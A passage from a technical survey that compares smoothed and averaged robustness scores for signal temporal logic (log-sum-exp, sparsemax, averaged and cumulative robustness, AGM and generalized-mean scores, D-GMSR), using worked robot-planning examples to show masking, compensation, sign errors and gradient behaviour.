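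Under LSE, repeating a conjunct lowers the score, although it would not change the exact minimum. If the battery requirement appears twice, trajectory A has four equal scores instead of three, and its overall score falls from −0.010 to −0.039 at β = 10. Regrouping the conjuncts changes neither the exact minimum nor the LSE score, provided LSE uses a single β.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to one predicate value is the product of the weights of the operators that enclose it, or a sum of such products if the value appears more than once. Welikala and colleagues write out these derivatives for every operator because earlier experiments relied on slower numerical estimates. The software library STLCG++ instead computes the gradient by automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks. Another library, GradSTL, uses an explicit derivative function that its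 developers formally proved correct.

### A sharp approximation still masks

Raising β corrects the signs but brings masking back. Masking already occurs in trajectory C at β = 10. If the robot stayed 6 metres from the obstacle instead of 4, the obstacle score would rise from 0.6 to 1.0, but the LSE score would rise by less than 0.001. At β = 25, a conjunct that scores 0.2 above the lowest one gets less than 1% of the lowest one's weight.

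Uzun and colleagues used this value, 25, and Gilpin and colleagues' measure in the test described earlier, where five conjuncts improved one after another. They then joined the same kind of requirements with "or". Only the requirement with the highest initial score improved noticeably, and its score stayed the highest until it became positive, which took many iterations.

Pursuing only the leading option is harmless if that option is feasible, since a disjunction needs only one success. If it is not feasible, the optimiser can get stuck, as it did on the vehicle path that never entered the circle, a run that also used a sharpness of 25. So making the maximum differentiable does not by itself lead an optimiser to try the other options.

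A possible remedy is *annealing*, which means starting with a low sharpness β and raising it during the optimisation. At low β, the LSE maximum spreads its gradient almost evenly over all the options, so several can improve before one dominates. For a conjunction such as C's, the goal's share of the gradient would rise from 45% at β = 1 to nearly 100% at β = 100. The objective in the final stage is then close to the exact robustness.

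Uzun and colleagues suggest annealing but do not test it. They note that in their kind of solver it requires additional decision variables and may undermine the proof that the solver converges, which is one of the main reasons to want a smooth score. The early stages also optimise a different objective. At β = 1, B ranks above both successful trajectories, so keeping β low for too long could move the search towards plans that neglect one requirement. A designer has to choose the starting value, the final value and the speed of the change, and good choices depend on the scale of the scores.

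### Sparsemax: no gradient beyond a threshold

Softmax weights also have a weakness that is almost the reverse of masking. Because the weights never reach zero, thousands of harmless time steps can together receive most of the gradient, which leaves less for the few steps that violate the formula.

For example, the simulated arm spent 18 or 19 samples (time steps) inside the zone and then waited just outside it for hundreds or thousands more. When Damera and colleagues lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds, with each operator's largest possible error held fixed, the share of the gradient that went to the samples inside the zone fell from 0.216 to 0.036 under the sound LSE. They prove that this share tends to zero as the wait grows if the gap between the harmless and violating samples is smaller than the permitted error.

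Their alternative builds on *sparsemax*, a function that Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016 as a sparse counterpart to softmax. The idea starts from the fact that the minimum of a list is also its smallest possible weighted average, the one that puts all the weight on the smallest score. Sparsemax robustness adds a penalty for concentrating the weight. Given scores a₁, …, aₘ and a positive number γ, it chooses non-negative weights p₁, …, pₘ that add up to 1 and make this expression as small as possible:

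p₁a₁ + … + pₘaₘ + (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₘ²) − γ/2

The result cannot exceed the true minimum, because putting all the weight on the smallest score gives exactly that score. It falls below the minimum by at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m), because the weighted average is at least the minimum and the squared weights add up to at least 1/m. This bound stays below γ/2 however many scores there are, whereas the LSE error bound grows with log m. A similar construction gives a lower bound for the maximum, so the score of a whole formula is sound and the designer can calculate its error bound in advance.

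The best weights are pᵢ = max(τ − aᵢ, 0)/γ, with the cut-off τ set so that they add up to 1. Any score at or above τ gets a weight of exactly zero. With γ = 0.2, trajectory C has τ = 0.3, so the goal conjunct gets all the weight. If the goal score rises to 0.5, τ becomes about 0.63, and the weights become roughly 0.67 for the goal and 0.17 for each of the other two conjuncts.

At this setting, A scores 0.033, B scores −0.05 and C scores 0.1. All three signs are correct, and C ranks above A. But C's extra clearance and charge get no gradient until the goal score comes close to them. Sparsemax shares the gradient among nearly equal scores and masks the rest as fully as the minimum does. It suits a designer who wants the optimiser to repair violations first. It gives no reward for exceeding a requirement that is already well satisfied.

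On the simulated arm, the violating samples received the whole gradient at every task length. Starting from trajectories that violated the formula, the optimiser typically needed one or two updates to find a satisfying one with sparsemax, compared with 4.5 to 19.5 with the sound LSE. One of the generalized-mean scores needed as few updates as sparsemax.

Damera and colleagues also report drawbacks of sparsemax. When several scores tie, sparsemax gives a lower value than the sound LSE with the same worst-case error. On the arm's violating trajectories, it was 0.17 below the exact score, compared with 0.13 for the sound LSE, so it rejects more plans that narrowly succeed. In the longest optimisation task, 3 of 32 runs never met the sparsemax constraint. A zero derivative also gives the solver no information about a time step that is about to become critical.

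### When zeros save computation

The zeros can speed up solvers that use second derivatives. These solvers need the Hessian, a table of how the derivative with respect to each variable changes as any variable changes. Software usually builds it from Hessian-vector products, each the table multiplied by a chosen vector. If many entries are known to be zero, one product can recover several columns, so fewer products are needed.

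*Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two robot arms that share a hand-off zone divided into cells. An "until" requirement for each scheduled visit keeps one arm out of a cell until the other has left. LSE gives every time step in an "until" window a positive weight, so the Hessian links every joint position in the window to every other. With 14 joints and a longest window of 86 steps, computing it takes 1,204 products. Sparsemax needs only 63 because it ignores most steps in each window.

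The solver finished 6.4 to 27 times faster than the sound LSE in CasADi and IPOPT, two standard optimisation tools, when it started from the plan of the previous control period. When it started from a reference motion instead, it was only 1.5 to 8.9 times faster. Sparsity explains only part of the larger gain, since the same solver was 3.9 to 7.0 times slower when it didn't use the extra zeros. The rest came from other differences between the two set-ups, such as running the solver's derivative code on 12 processor threads while CasADi's ran on one.

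Solving speed can determine whether the method is usable on a moving robot. In a test where the controller replanned every 0.5 seconds and looked 2 seconds ahead, each full planning cycle with sparsemax took 0.11 to 0.40 seconds. With LSE, the solve alone took 0.46 to 1.35 seconds, so it often missed the 0.5-second deadline.

The zeros also have to be tracked, because they move as the trajectory changes. CasADi determines sparsity only from which variables enter a formula, so it finds the same pattern for sparsemax as for LSE. Damera and colleagues had to read the zeros from the current trajectory and check at each step that they still held. In a harder scene with 64 overlapping cells, this extra work took more time than the zeros saved. A solve took 5.67 seconds with the extra zeros and 3.66 seconds without them, although both were much faster than the LSE solver, which took 31.39 seconds.

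## What goes wrong when robustness is simply summed or averaged?

At settings sharp enough to give reliable signs, LSE and sparsemax stay close to the minimum, so a requirement with a comfortable score has little influence on the total. The arithmetic mean always gives every requirement the same influence. For the three trajectories it produces these scores:

| Trajectory | Goal, obstacle, battery | Minimum | Mean |
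|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.05, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.583 |
| C | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.433 |

The mean ranks C above A, which the minimum cannot do, but it ranks B first, and B's robot never reaches the goal.

### Compensation

B comes first because of *compensation*, where a gain on one requirement offsets a loss on another. Under the mean, a 0.1 gain on the battery exactly offsets a 0.1 loss on the goal. With the other two scores at 0.9, B's mean stays positive until the goal score falls to −1.8, which means the robot never comes within 5.6 metres of the goal.

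Summing over time causes the same problem. Suppose a robot must avoid an obstacle at each of ten steps. One run scores +0.5 at the first nine steps and −0.5 at the tenth, where it collides, for a total of 4.0. Another run stays safe and scores +0.3 at every step, for a total of 3.0. Both the sum and the average rank the run that collides above the safe one.

No fixed penalty weight on negative scores is always large enough to make the total negative. In this example, the collision needs a weight above 9. If the robot only grazes the obstacle, with a score of −0.05, the weight has to exceed 90. A high mean could be required instead. If no score can exceed 1, a mean above 2/3 guarantees that all three conjuncts are positive, but A and C both fail that test. With 300 predicate values, the threshold rises to about 0.997.

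For "or", the mean errs in the opposite direction. A robot at the left charger with a score of 0.2 has satisfied "left charger or right charger", but if its score for the right charger is −0.6, the mean is −0.2. The mean always lies between the minimum and the maximum, so it can be positive when an "and" is violated and negative when an "or" is satisfied. A formula that contains both operators can therefore get the wrong sign in either direction.

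The mean also depends on how the designer writes the formula. Averaging the obstacle and battery scores first, then averaging the result with the goal score, lowers C from 0.433 to 0.35. Listing the battery requirement twice raises it from 0.433 to 0.475. Neither change affects the minimum.

The mean is attractive because of its gradient. In the earlier example with 300 predicate values, its derivative with respect to each value is 1/300, so any improvement at any step raises the score.

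### Four scores that average selectively

Published designs are meant to keep some of this benefit without averaging everything. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) introduced *averaged STL* for falsification. *Temporal Logic as Filtering* (Rodionova, Bartocci and colleagues, 2015) treated the timed operators of metric temporal logic as filters, like those that smooth an audio signal, and used them for monitoring.

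The other two designs are for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and replans. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) introduces discrete average space robustness, and *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) introduces cumulative robustness.

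| Score | Averages or adds over time | Keeps the minimum or maximum | Does a positive value imply satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete average space robustness | "always", "until" | "and", "or", "eventually" | no |
| Filtering | "eventually", "until" | "and", "or", "always" | yes |
| Averaged STL | optional averaged versions of the timed operators | "and", "or", ordinary timed operators | depends on the operator |
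| Cumulative robustness | "eventually", "until" | "and", "or", "always" | yes |

All four keep the minimum for "and", so a full battery cannot make up for a missed goal, but conjuncts can still mask one another. AGM robustness, by contrast, averages over conjuncts as well as time steps.

### Averaging "always"

Discrete average space robustness scores "always φ" as the mean of φ's scores over the interval. If φ scores r_a, …, r_b at steps a to b, the result is

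(r_a + … + r_b) / (b − a + 1)

One line of the published definition starts the sum at the time of evaluation, but the paper's counterexample and optimisation problem both start it at the beginning of the interval.

For "φ₁ until φ₂", the score takes each moment t′ at which φ₂ may occur and computes

½ × (mean of φ₁ from now to t′ + score of φ₂ at t′)

Averaging semantics can average the scores for the two halves of a requirement and keep the largest result, so a high score on one half can offset a failure on the other. If a gripper stays closed with a score of 0.8 but the arm's best score for reaching the toaster slot is −0.5, the result is 0.15, although the arm never reaches the slot.

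If a formula has no negations, this score is never below the exact robustness, because each mean is at least as large as the minimum it replaces. A negative score therefore always indicates a violation, but a positive score does not guarantee that the formula is satisfied. Lindemann and Dimarogonas point this out with the formula "always x ≥ 0", for which the mean can be positive while x is negative at one step. The run with one collision in ten steps, for example, scores 0.4.

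Extra constraints can repair the averaged score. For "always", the solver must keep every predicate at zero or above at each step of the interval. For "eventually", it must do this only at one time chosen in advance. For "until", it must keep φ₂ at zero or above at the chosen time and φ₁ at zero or above up to that time. The average then ranks only plans that already satisfy the formula.

Choosing the times in advance also makes the problem quick to solve. With linear dynamics, linear predicates and no "or", the controller has to solve only a convex quadratic programme, for which standard solvers reliably find the best solution. Averaging accounts for only part of this simplification, because fixing the times would also remove the yes-or-no variables from the exact score's problem, and maximising the minimum would then be a linear programme.

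Choosing the visit times in advance can make the solver miss plans that the formula allows. Suppose a robot must visit two regions, each between steps 5 and 15. The algorithm of Lindemann and Dimarogonas gives the visits separate times, in case the regions don't overlap, and here it selects steps 5 and 10. If the robot needs seven steps to reach the region assigned to step 5, the solver finds no plan, even though the robot could visit both regions by step 15. Lindemann and Dimarogonas acknowledge that their algorithm can fail to find suitable times when they exist, and that the times it returns may be infeasible. Their guarantee that the controller satisfies the formula holds only if the solver finds a plan at every step.

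The constraints also recover only whether the formula is satisfied, not by what margin. In one example, a pump with a limited total supply fills a water tank whose level must be at least 1 from 144 to 216 seconds and from 372 to 444 seconds. The controller samples the level every 12 seconds, which gives 14 samples in the two periods.

| Objective | Smallest excess over the limit | Sum of the excess over 14 samples |
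|---|---|---|
| exact robustness | 0.215 | 3.01 |
| average, with constraints | 0 | 5.12 |

The plan optimized for the exact score has a sum 14 times its minimum, so it held the water at a steady 0.215 above the limit. The averaged plan stored more water early in each period and let the level fall to the limit by the end. It can absorb a larger disturbance between 150 and 200 seconds, but the slightest drop at 216 seconds breaks the requirement. Lindemann and Dimarogonas suggest exact robustness for safety-critical systems and the average for systems whose constraints are mostly soft. A designer could also require a margin of at least 0.1 instead of zero, then use the average to choose among the plans that meet it.

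### Counting only the successes

A plain average works poorly for "eventually" because one success satisfies the operator. A robot that scores 0.1 at one step and −0.5 at the other 19 has reached its goal, but its average is −0.47. The other three designs avoid this by keeping negative values out of the positive score.

The filtering approach has no negative values. It takes a signal that is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, and scores "eventually" as the share of the time window in which the statement holds. The same rule covers "once", the counterpart of "eventually" for the past. Suppose p is true from step 2 to step 6, and the formula asks whether p was true at some point between 1 and 4 steps ago. The score is 1/4 at step 3, rises to 1 at steps 6 and 7, and falls back to 1/4 at step 10. Rodionova and colleagues also allow a bell-shaped window instead of this rectangular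 one, which makes the score less sensitive to small timing errors at the edges.

This score averages truth values, although Mehdipour and colleagues later described it as average robustness. A signal far above its threshold therefore counts no more than one just above it. In discrete time, the score is positive exactly when the formula holds, but in continuous time, a formula that holds only for a single instant can score zero. Every violation also scores zero, so a robot that misses the goal by 10 centimetres gets the same score as one that never moves. Rodionova and colleagues leave a more informative score for violations to future work.

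This method would not work for "always", because a single success would make the score positive. Rodionova and colleagues therefore keep the minimum for that operator, as do Haghighi and colleagues. As a result, "always φ" and the logically equivalent "not eventually not φ" no longer get the same score.

### Rewarding an early success

Averaged STL adds new operators and leaves the old ones unchanged, so a designer can choose where to average. Akazaki and Hasuo illustrate the purpose with an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Opening after 1 millisecond is better than opening after 9.99, but exact robustness gives both the same score.

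For "eventually φ" between times a and b, the averaged operator works as follows:

1. Replace every negative score of φ with zero.
2. At each time τ in the interval, take the highest score reached so far.
3. Average these running maxima from a to b.

If the airbag signal jumps from −1 to 1 when the airbag opens, opening after 1 millisecond scores 0.9 and opening after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001. The operator gives a higher score when a signal succeeds earlier or more strongly, but staying in the desired state longer doesn't raise the score because the running maximum never falls.

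A separate negative score follows the same steps but replaces positive values with zero. It is −0.1 for the early airbag and −0.999 for the late one. Adding the two scores would give the late airbag −0.998, even though it met the deadline. Akazaki and Hasuo keep the scores separate to prevent this cancellation. A positive score above zero means the signal has satisfied "eventually φ", but a negative score below zero doesn't imply a violation.

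The averaged "always" uses a running minimum in the same way, so it can be positive for a requirement that holds at first and fails later. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore keep the ordinary "always" for the required period and use "and" to add an averaged one for some time afterwards. For example, a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 50 milliseconds, and preferably longer. A positive score for the combined formula still proves that the original requirement holds.

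They tested these changes on a simulated automatic transmission, allowing each search for a violation up to 1,000 simulations. The table shows how many searches found a violation for three of the requirements.

| Behaviour that violates the requirement | Exact robustness | With averaged operators |
|---|---|---|
| reaching fourth gear within 4 seconds | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| keeping the engine below 2,000 rpm for 40 seconds | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
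| exceeding 85 km/h within 10 seconds with the engine below 4,500 rpm | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The largest gain came with gears, where exact robustness was least informative. A gear is either engaged or not, so the exact score had only two possible values and could not show that a search was getting closer. With the averaged extension, a run that reached fourth gear after 6 seconds scored lower than one that took 9, which pointed the search towards faster shifts. The extra operator made no difference to the success rate for speed, which already varies continuously. The time per simulation hardly changed, because the algorithm's running time grows linearly with the length of the recorded signal.

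### Rewarding a long success

Haghighi and colleagues adopted the separate positive and negative scores but wanted to reward staying in the desired state. Their positive score for "eventually φ" is the sum of φ's positive scores over all steps in the interval. In one example, a signal must enter the range between 1 and 3 within 10 steps. Two signals both reach the middle of the range, so both have an exact robustness of 1, but the cumulative score is 2.5 for the one that arrives late and 7.5 for the one that arrives early and stays.

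The positive cumulative score is above zero if and only if the exact robustness is, so a score above zero proves that the formula is satisfied. But the size of the score doesn't measure how large a disturbance the plan can withstand. A plan with ten steps at 0.05 scores 0.5, which is higher than a plan with one step at 0.4. If every step's value fell by 0.1, the ten-step plan would fail and the one-step plan would still succeed. The ten-step plan is safer when disturbances are brief and affect different steps independently.

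Haghighi and colleagues tested plans under that kind of disturbance, using a simulated system that had to keep moving between two regions and reach each within 4 steps. They planned without noise, then added random noise at every step. The plans that maximised cumulative robustness satisfied the formula in 44.9% of runs, which is less than half but well above the 10.5% for plans that maximised a smoothed exact score. The paper reports a margin of error of 1 percentage point, which looks too small for samples of 328 and 273 runs. Sampling error would be about 5 and 4 points, still far less than the gap between the two results.

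The weakness of the positive score is that it is zero, with no gradient, for nearly every trajectory that violates the formula. The negative score doesn't help, because it comes with no guarantee about satisfaction. Haghighi and colleagues therefore optimise in three stages:

1. Raise the smoothed exact robustness until it is positive.
2. Raise the smoothed cumulative robustness until its gradient is nearly zero.
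3. Reduce the control cost until the smoothed cumulative robustness falls to a chosen threshold.

The last two stages cannot be merged into one weighted objective, because the cost could push the cumulative score back to zero, where the gradient vanishes. In a path-planning task with two vehicles, the vehicles arrived earlier and stayed longer under the full procedure, but it took 18.3 seconds, compared with 13.4 seconds for optimising the smoothed exact robustness alone.

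Smoothing also weakens the guarantee. To make the score differentiable, Haghighi and colleagues replace max(0, a) with (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βa)), which is positive even when a is negative. If a robot spends all 20 steps just outside the goal area, with a = −0.1 at each step, the smoothed sum at β = 10 is about 0.63, although the robot never arrives. The threshold in the third stage has to be higher than this kind of error, or reducing the cost can make a successful plan fail. The final plan therefore still needs a check with the exact robustness.

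## Can averages be built that keep the correct sign?

A sign-preserving average never adds positive and negative scores together, so they cannot offset each other. It first checks whether the formula holds, then averages only the scores with the matching sign (positive if it holds, negative if it does not) and counts the others as zero.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Mehdipour and colleagues built AGM robustness from two familiar means. The arithmetic mean of m numbers is their sum divided by m, and the geometric mean is the m-th root of their product. For scores a₁, …, aₘ between −1 and 1, the rules are:

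| Operator | Score if satisfied | Score if violated |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | geometric mean of the 1 + aᵢ, minus 1 | arithmetic mean of the min(aᵢ, 0) |
| "or", "eventually" | arithmetic mean of the max(aᵢ, 0) | 1 minus the geometric mean of the 1 − aᵢ |

"And" and "or" combine the scores of different subformulas, while "always" and "eventually" combine the scores of one subformula at m time steps. The left column applies to "and" if every score is positive, and to "or" if at least one score is positive.

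If every conjunct has a positive score, every factor 1 + aᵢ is above 1, so their geometric mean is above 1 and the result is positive. If any conjunct has a negative score, the rule averages only zeros and negative numbers, so the result is negative. The rule for "or" is the same with the signs reversed.

The 2019 paper gives no rule for "until", and Uzun and colleagues object that AGM robustness covers only some formulas. In discrete time a rule is easy to add, because "until" can be written with "and" and "or".

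If the goal, obstacle and battery requirements keep their exact scores and only the final "and" uses the new rule, the three trajectories score as follows:

- A: (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1)^(1/3) − 1 = 0.1
- B: (−0.05 + 0 + 0)/3 = −0.017
- C: (1.1 × 1.6 × 1.6)^(1/3) − 1 = 0.412

C now ranks above A, and B comes last.

For a satisfied conjunction, the derivative with respect to aᵢ is the geometric mean divided by m(1 + aᵢ). In trajectory C, the goal gets 42% of the gradient and the other two conjuncts get 29% each. Since 1 + aᵢ lies between 1 and 2, the lowest conjunct never gets more than twice the weight of any other. The AGM robustness of a satisfied conjunction is therefore close to the plain mean (for C, 0.412 compared with 0.433).

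Like the plain mean, it is also sensitive to how the formula is written. Grouping the obstacle and battery requirements first lowers C from 0.412 to 0.327, and listing the battery requirement twice raises it from 0.412 to 0.457. Neither change can flip the sign, and the score never falls when a conjunct's score rises.

### The jump at the boundary

Suppose B's robot comes 12 centimetres closer to the goal, to a distance of 1.98 metres, just inside the goal area. This new trajectory, D, has scores of (0.01, 0.9, 0.9), and its AGM score is 0.539, compared with −0.017 for B.

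Nearly all of that rise happens at the 2-metre line. The score climbs gradually to 0 as the robot approaches the line from outside, then jumps to 0.534 just inside it. A similar jump occurs with only two conjuncts, where scores of (0, 1) give 0 and scores of (0.01, 1) give 0.42.

This happens because the rule adds 1 to each score before multiplying. A barely satisfied conjunct contributes a factor of about 1, which leaves the product of the other factors almost unchanged. Those factors therefore count in full as soon as the last violation disappears.

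The scores for "or" and "eventually" jump from a negative value to about 0 when a violated formula becomes satisfied. If a robot has four steps to reach a goal, scores −1 at three of them and gets closer and closer to the goal at the fourth, its "eventually" score rises only to −0.682 before it jumps to just above 0. The published rule for "or" also treats a highest score of exactly 0 as a violation. Scores of (0, −1) therefore give −0.414 although the exact robustness is 0, so the sign guarantee can fail when the exact robustness is 0.

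The gradient gives an optimiser no information about the jump ahead. Mehdipour and colleagues describe the score as non-smooth on the boundary and use subgradient methods with shrinking steps, but the theory behind those methods deals with kinks, where the slope changes abruptly but the value does not. A learner that only compares the scores of sampled trajectories may benefit from the jump, because it acts as a bonus for success. For a monitor, the jump makes the score sensitive to small measurement errors. If a robot with plenty of clearance and charge stops 2 metres from the goal, an error of a few millimetres determines whether its score is about 0 or above 0.5.

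### While the formula is violated

In a violated conjunction, AGM robustness counts satisfied conjuncts as zero, so they get no gradient, just as they get none under the minimum. Mehdipour and colleagues' statement that the gradient is non-zero wherever the score is smooth can therefore be true only of the gradient as a whole. For trajectory B, the derivative is 1/3 for the goal and 0 for the obstacle and the battery. An optimiser can use up all the spare clearance and charge to bring the robot slightly closer to the goal, and the score will rise throughout.

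Violated conjuncts can still compensate for one another. Scores of (−0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, −0.1) both give −0.1. Each violated conjunct has the same derivative, 1/m, so the gradient puts no extra weight on the worst violation.

The same arithmetic applies to time steps. Suppose a robot must stay clear of an obstacle for 100 steps. One run collides once, with a score of −0.5, and is safe at the other 99 steps. Another run grazes the obstacle at every step, with a score of −0.01. The AGM scores are −0.005 and −0.01, so the run with the serious collision ranks higher. Both signs are correct, which is enough for a designer who only needs to know whether each run met the specification. But these scores will push a learner that has not yet found a successful trajectory towards short, deep violations.

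### "Eventually" comes to mean "for as long as possible"

For the formula "at some time from step 1 to step 4, the signal exceeds 0.5", Mehdipour and colleagues compare three signals with an exact robustness of 0.5. Their AGM scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A signal gets 0.5 if it stays at its peak for all four steps and 0.125 if it does so for only one. (These figures leave out a factor of ½ that the paper's own definition applies to predicates.)

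Mehdipour and colleagues interpret the new operator as an instruction to satisfy the requirement as strongly, as early and for as long as possible. The average doesn't directly reward early success, since one success at step 1 scores the same as one at step 4. Succeeding early helps only because it leaves more time to keep satisfying the requirement. The averaged operator of Akazaki and Hasuo rewards an early success and ignores how long it lasts.

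In two tasks, plans based on AGM robustness reached a region earlier. In the two-region task where the exact solver entered the first region only at step 10, gradient ascent on AGM robustness found a route that was inside it at steps 9 and 10. In another task, a plan that maximised a log-sum-exp score was in one region only at step 10, while the AGM plan was there from step 8 to step 10.

A longer stay gives some protection against delays, but the formula doesn't require it. A robot that needs to touch a charging station once may linger there when it could be doing something else. Scores also depend on the length of the time window. One step at 0.1 within a 20-step window scores 0.005, and doubling the window halves the score even though the robot did the same thing.

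"Or" changes in a similar way. Two options with scores 1 and 0.2 give 0.6, and only a trajectory that fully satisfies both options gets 1. This suits a designer who wants a backup, but it is odd for alternatives such as "take the left corridor or the right one", where no trajectory can get more than half of the possible score.

### The score no longer measures the margin

Mehdipour and colleagues write that any perturbation up to the AGM score leaves the verdict unchanged. Trajectory C is a counterexample. It scores 0.412 but fails if the goal predicate drops by 0.15. Trajectory D scores 0.539 and fails after a drop of just over 0.01.

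For a satisfied conjunction, the AGM score is at least the minimum of the conjuncts' scores, and equals it only if all the conjuncts have the same score. For a satisfied "or" or "eventually", the AGM score is at most the maximum, so it does not overestimate the margin. The claim therefore holds for a satisfied formula that uses only "or" and "eventually" on its predicates, but it can fail if the formula includes "and" or "always".

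Mehdipour and colleagues support their claim with an "eventually" example. One signal scores 0.1 at each of four steps and has an AGM score of 0.1. Another scores 0.1 at only one step and has an exact robustness of 0.1. A disturbance larger than 0.1 at that step makes only the second signal violate "eventually", but a disturbance of that size at all four steps makes both violate it. The comparison reverses for "always". A signal with scores of 0.001, 0.135, 0.135 and 0.135 also has an AGM score of 0.1, but a drop of 0.002 at its worst step would violate "always". A signal with an exact robustness of 0.1 would survive that drop.

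### Continuous time and unfinished runs

A path checked only at discrete steps can pass through an obstacle between two of them. For this reason, Mehdipour and colleagues wrote a continuous-time version of AGM robustness in a second 2019 paper. Integrals over the interval from a to b replace the sums and products. If r(τ) is the score of φ at time τ, the satisfied cases are:

- "eventually φ": (1/(b − a)) × ∫ max(r(τ), 0) dτ
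- "always φ": exp((1/(b − a)) × ∫ log(1 + r(τ)) dτ) − 1

The violated cases follow by negation, and "and" and "or" keep their earlier formulas. To decide which case applies, the program must still check whether r(τ) reaches zero anywhere in the interval. Mehdipour and colleagues do not specify how to check this, because the method depends on how the software represents signals. If a simulator supplies only samples, the program can still miss the collision between two samples, even with the integral.

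They use an arithmetic mean for "eventually" because one large success is enough to satisfy it, and an arithmetic mean responds strongly to a large value. "Always" needs every moment to go well, so they use a geometric mean, which penalises unevenness. They expect a single moment close to violation to have a significant effect.

The effect is small in practice because of the added 1. Suppose a requirement must hold for 10 seconds, and its score is 0.5 except for a tenth of a second, when it is 0.001. The "always" score is 0.494, and an arithmetic mean would be 0.495. A geometric mean without the added 1 would be 0.470. A designer would not notice the near miss from any of these scores.

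*Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) extends AGM robustness to time window temporal logic, a language for sequences of tasks with explicit time windows, and uses it to guide a planner that grows a tree of possible paths. It also defines an interval of possible scores for unfinished trajectories. For example, suppose "always" covers four steps and the first two score 0.5. If the other two score −1, the final AGM score will be −0.5, and if they score 1, it will be 0.732. A monitor can report this range and narrow it with each new step.

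### Weights and power means

*Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2021) attaches weights to the Boolean and temporal operators so that the designer can state which requirements matter more. The weights change the robustness score but never whether a trajectory satisfies the formula.

In a weighted geometric mean, giving the goal a weight of 3 and the other two conjuncts a weight of 1 each lowers C's AGM score from 0.412 to 0.278, the same value as if the goal appeared three times in the formula. The same weights in the arithmetic mean change B's score from −0.017 to −0.03. Weights on time steps could favour early visits, which the unweighted "eventually" does not. No positive weights can turn a violation into a positive score.

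A designer can also change the kind of mean. The *power mean* of order p raises each number to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Order 1 is the arithmetic mean, and order −1 is the harmonic mean. The power mean approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the minimum as p approaches minus infinity, and the maximum as p approaches infinity.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2025), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, use power means to define a family of scores. As Damera and colleagues describe it, each member has two orders, p and q. A satisfied conjunction gets the power mean of order p of its conjuncts' scores. A violated conjunction gets minus the power mean of order q of the sizes of its violations, with satisfied conjuncts counted as zero. The score for "or" follows from this one by negation. The sign is correct for every choice of p and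 q.

The order p determines how much a low score matters:

| Order p | Mean | Trajectory C | Trajectory D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 0.433 | 0.603 |
| 0 | geometric | 0.330 | 0.201 |
| −1 | harmonic | 0.225 | 0.029 |
| minus infinity | minimum | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With the arithmetic mean, D ranks above C, although D's robot is only 2 centimetres inside the goal area. C ranks higher in the other three rows. The order of the mean also determines whether the score jumps when a conjunct crosses zero. At order 0 and below, the mean falls to zero as any conjunct approaches zero, so the score doesn't jump. At positive orders, the other conjuncts keep the mean above zero, so the score jumps. AGM robustness also jumps, even though it uses a geometric mean, because it adds 1 to the scores before averaging them.

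The order q does the same for violations. B's score is −0.017 at order 1 and −0.029 at order 2, and it approaches −0.05 as the order goes to infinity. Higher orders give more weight to the worst violation, so smaller violations in other conjuncts offset it less.

No finite order makes the score recover the true margin. Damera and colleagues point out that the score of a conjunction is never below the minimum, so a solver that keeps the score above a required margin has shown that the formula holds, but not that it holds by that margin. If the geometric mean of m scores is g and no score exceeds 1, every score is at least g^m. For C, this bound is 0.036, about a third of the true margin. For a mean of 0.5 over 20 time steps, it is only about one millionth.

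The gradient spreads much more widely than with sparsemax. Damera and colleagues examined plans for the two-arm hand-off task that met every requirement. With orders 0 and 1, the derivative was non-zero for 76% of the pairs of constraints and joint positions that could affect each other, compared with 8% for sparsemax.

### D-GMSR: one formula for both cases

AGM robustness and its extension switch between separate rules. Uzun and colleagues wanted a score whose derivative changes continuously everywhere, because the convergence proofs for many solvers assume this. Their D-GMSR, a smooth generalized-mean score for discrete-time signals, puts both cases into a single expression. For "and" with scores y₁, …, yₘ it is

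h(y) = √M₀ − √Mₚ

- M₀ = (ε^W + the product of all max(yᵢ, 0)^(2wᵢ))^(1/W)
- Mₚ = (ε^p + (1/W) × the sum of all wᵢ × |min(yᵢ, 0)|^(2p))^(1/p)

The weights wᵢ are positive integers with sum W, p is a positive integer, and ε is a small positive number, which Uzun and colleagues set to 10⁻⁸ in their examples. For "or", the score is −h(−y). "Always", "eventually" and "until" combine these two functions the way exact robustness combines the minimum and maximum.

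M₀ depends only on the positive parts of the scores and Mₚ only on the negative parts. The sign of h follows from three cases:

1. If all scores are positive, the sum in Mₚ is zero, so Mₚ equals ε. The product in M₀ is positive, so M₀ exceeds ε and h is positive.
2. If any score is negative, its positive part is zero and so is the product. M₀ equals ε, Mₚ exceeds ε, and h is negative.
3. If the lowest score is exactly zero, both terms equal ε and h is zero.

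The score therefore always has the same sign as the minimum, including when the minimum is zero, which is not true of AGM robustness for "or". By induction, the score is sound and complete for whole formulas.

Squaring makes the score smooth. The function max(y, 0) has a kink at zero, but its square has a slope of 2 × max(y, 0), which changes continuously. The square root in h has an infinite slope at zero, and adding ε avoids this by keeping M₀ and Mₚ from reaching zero.

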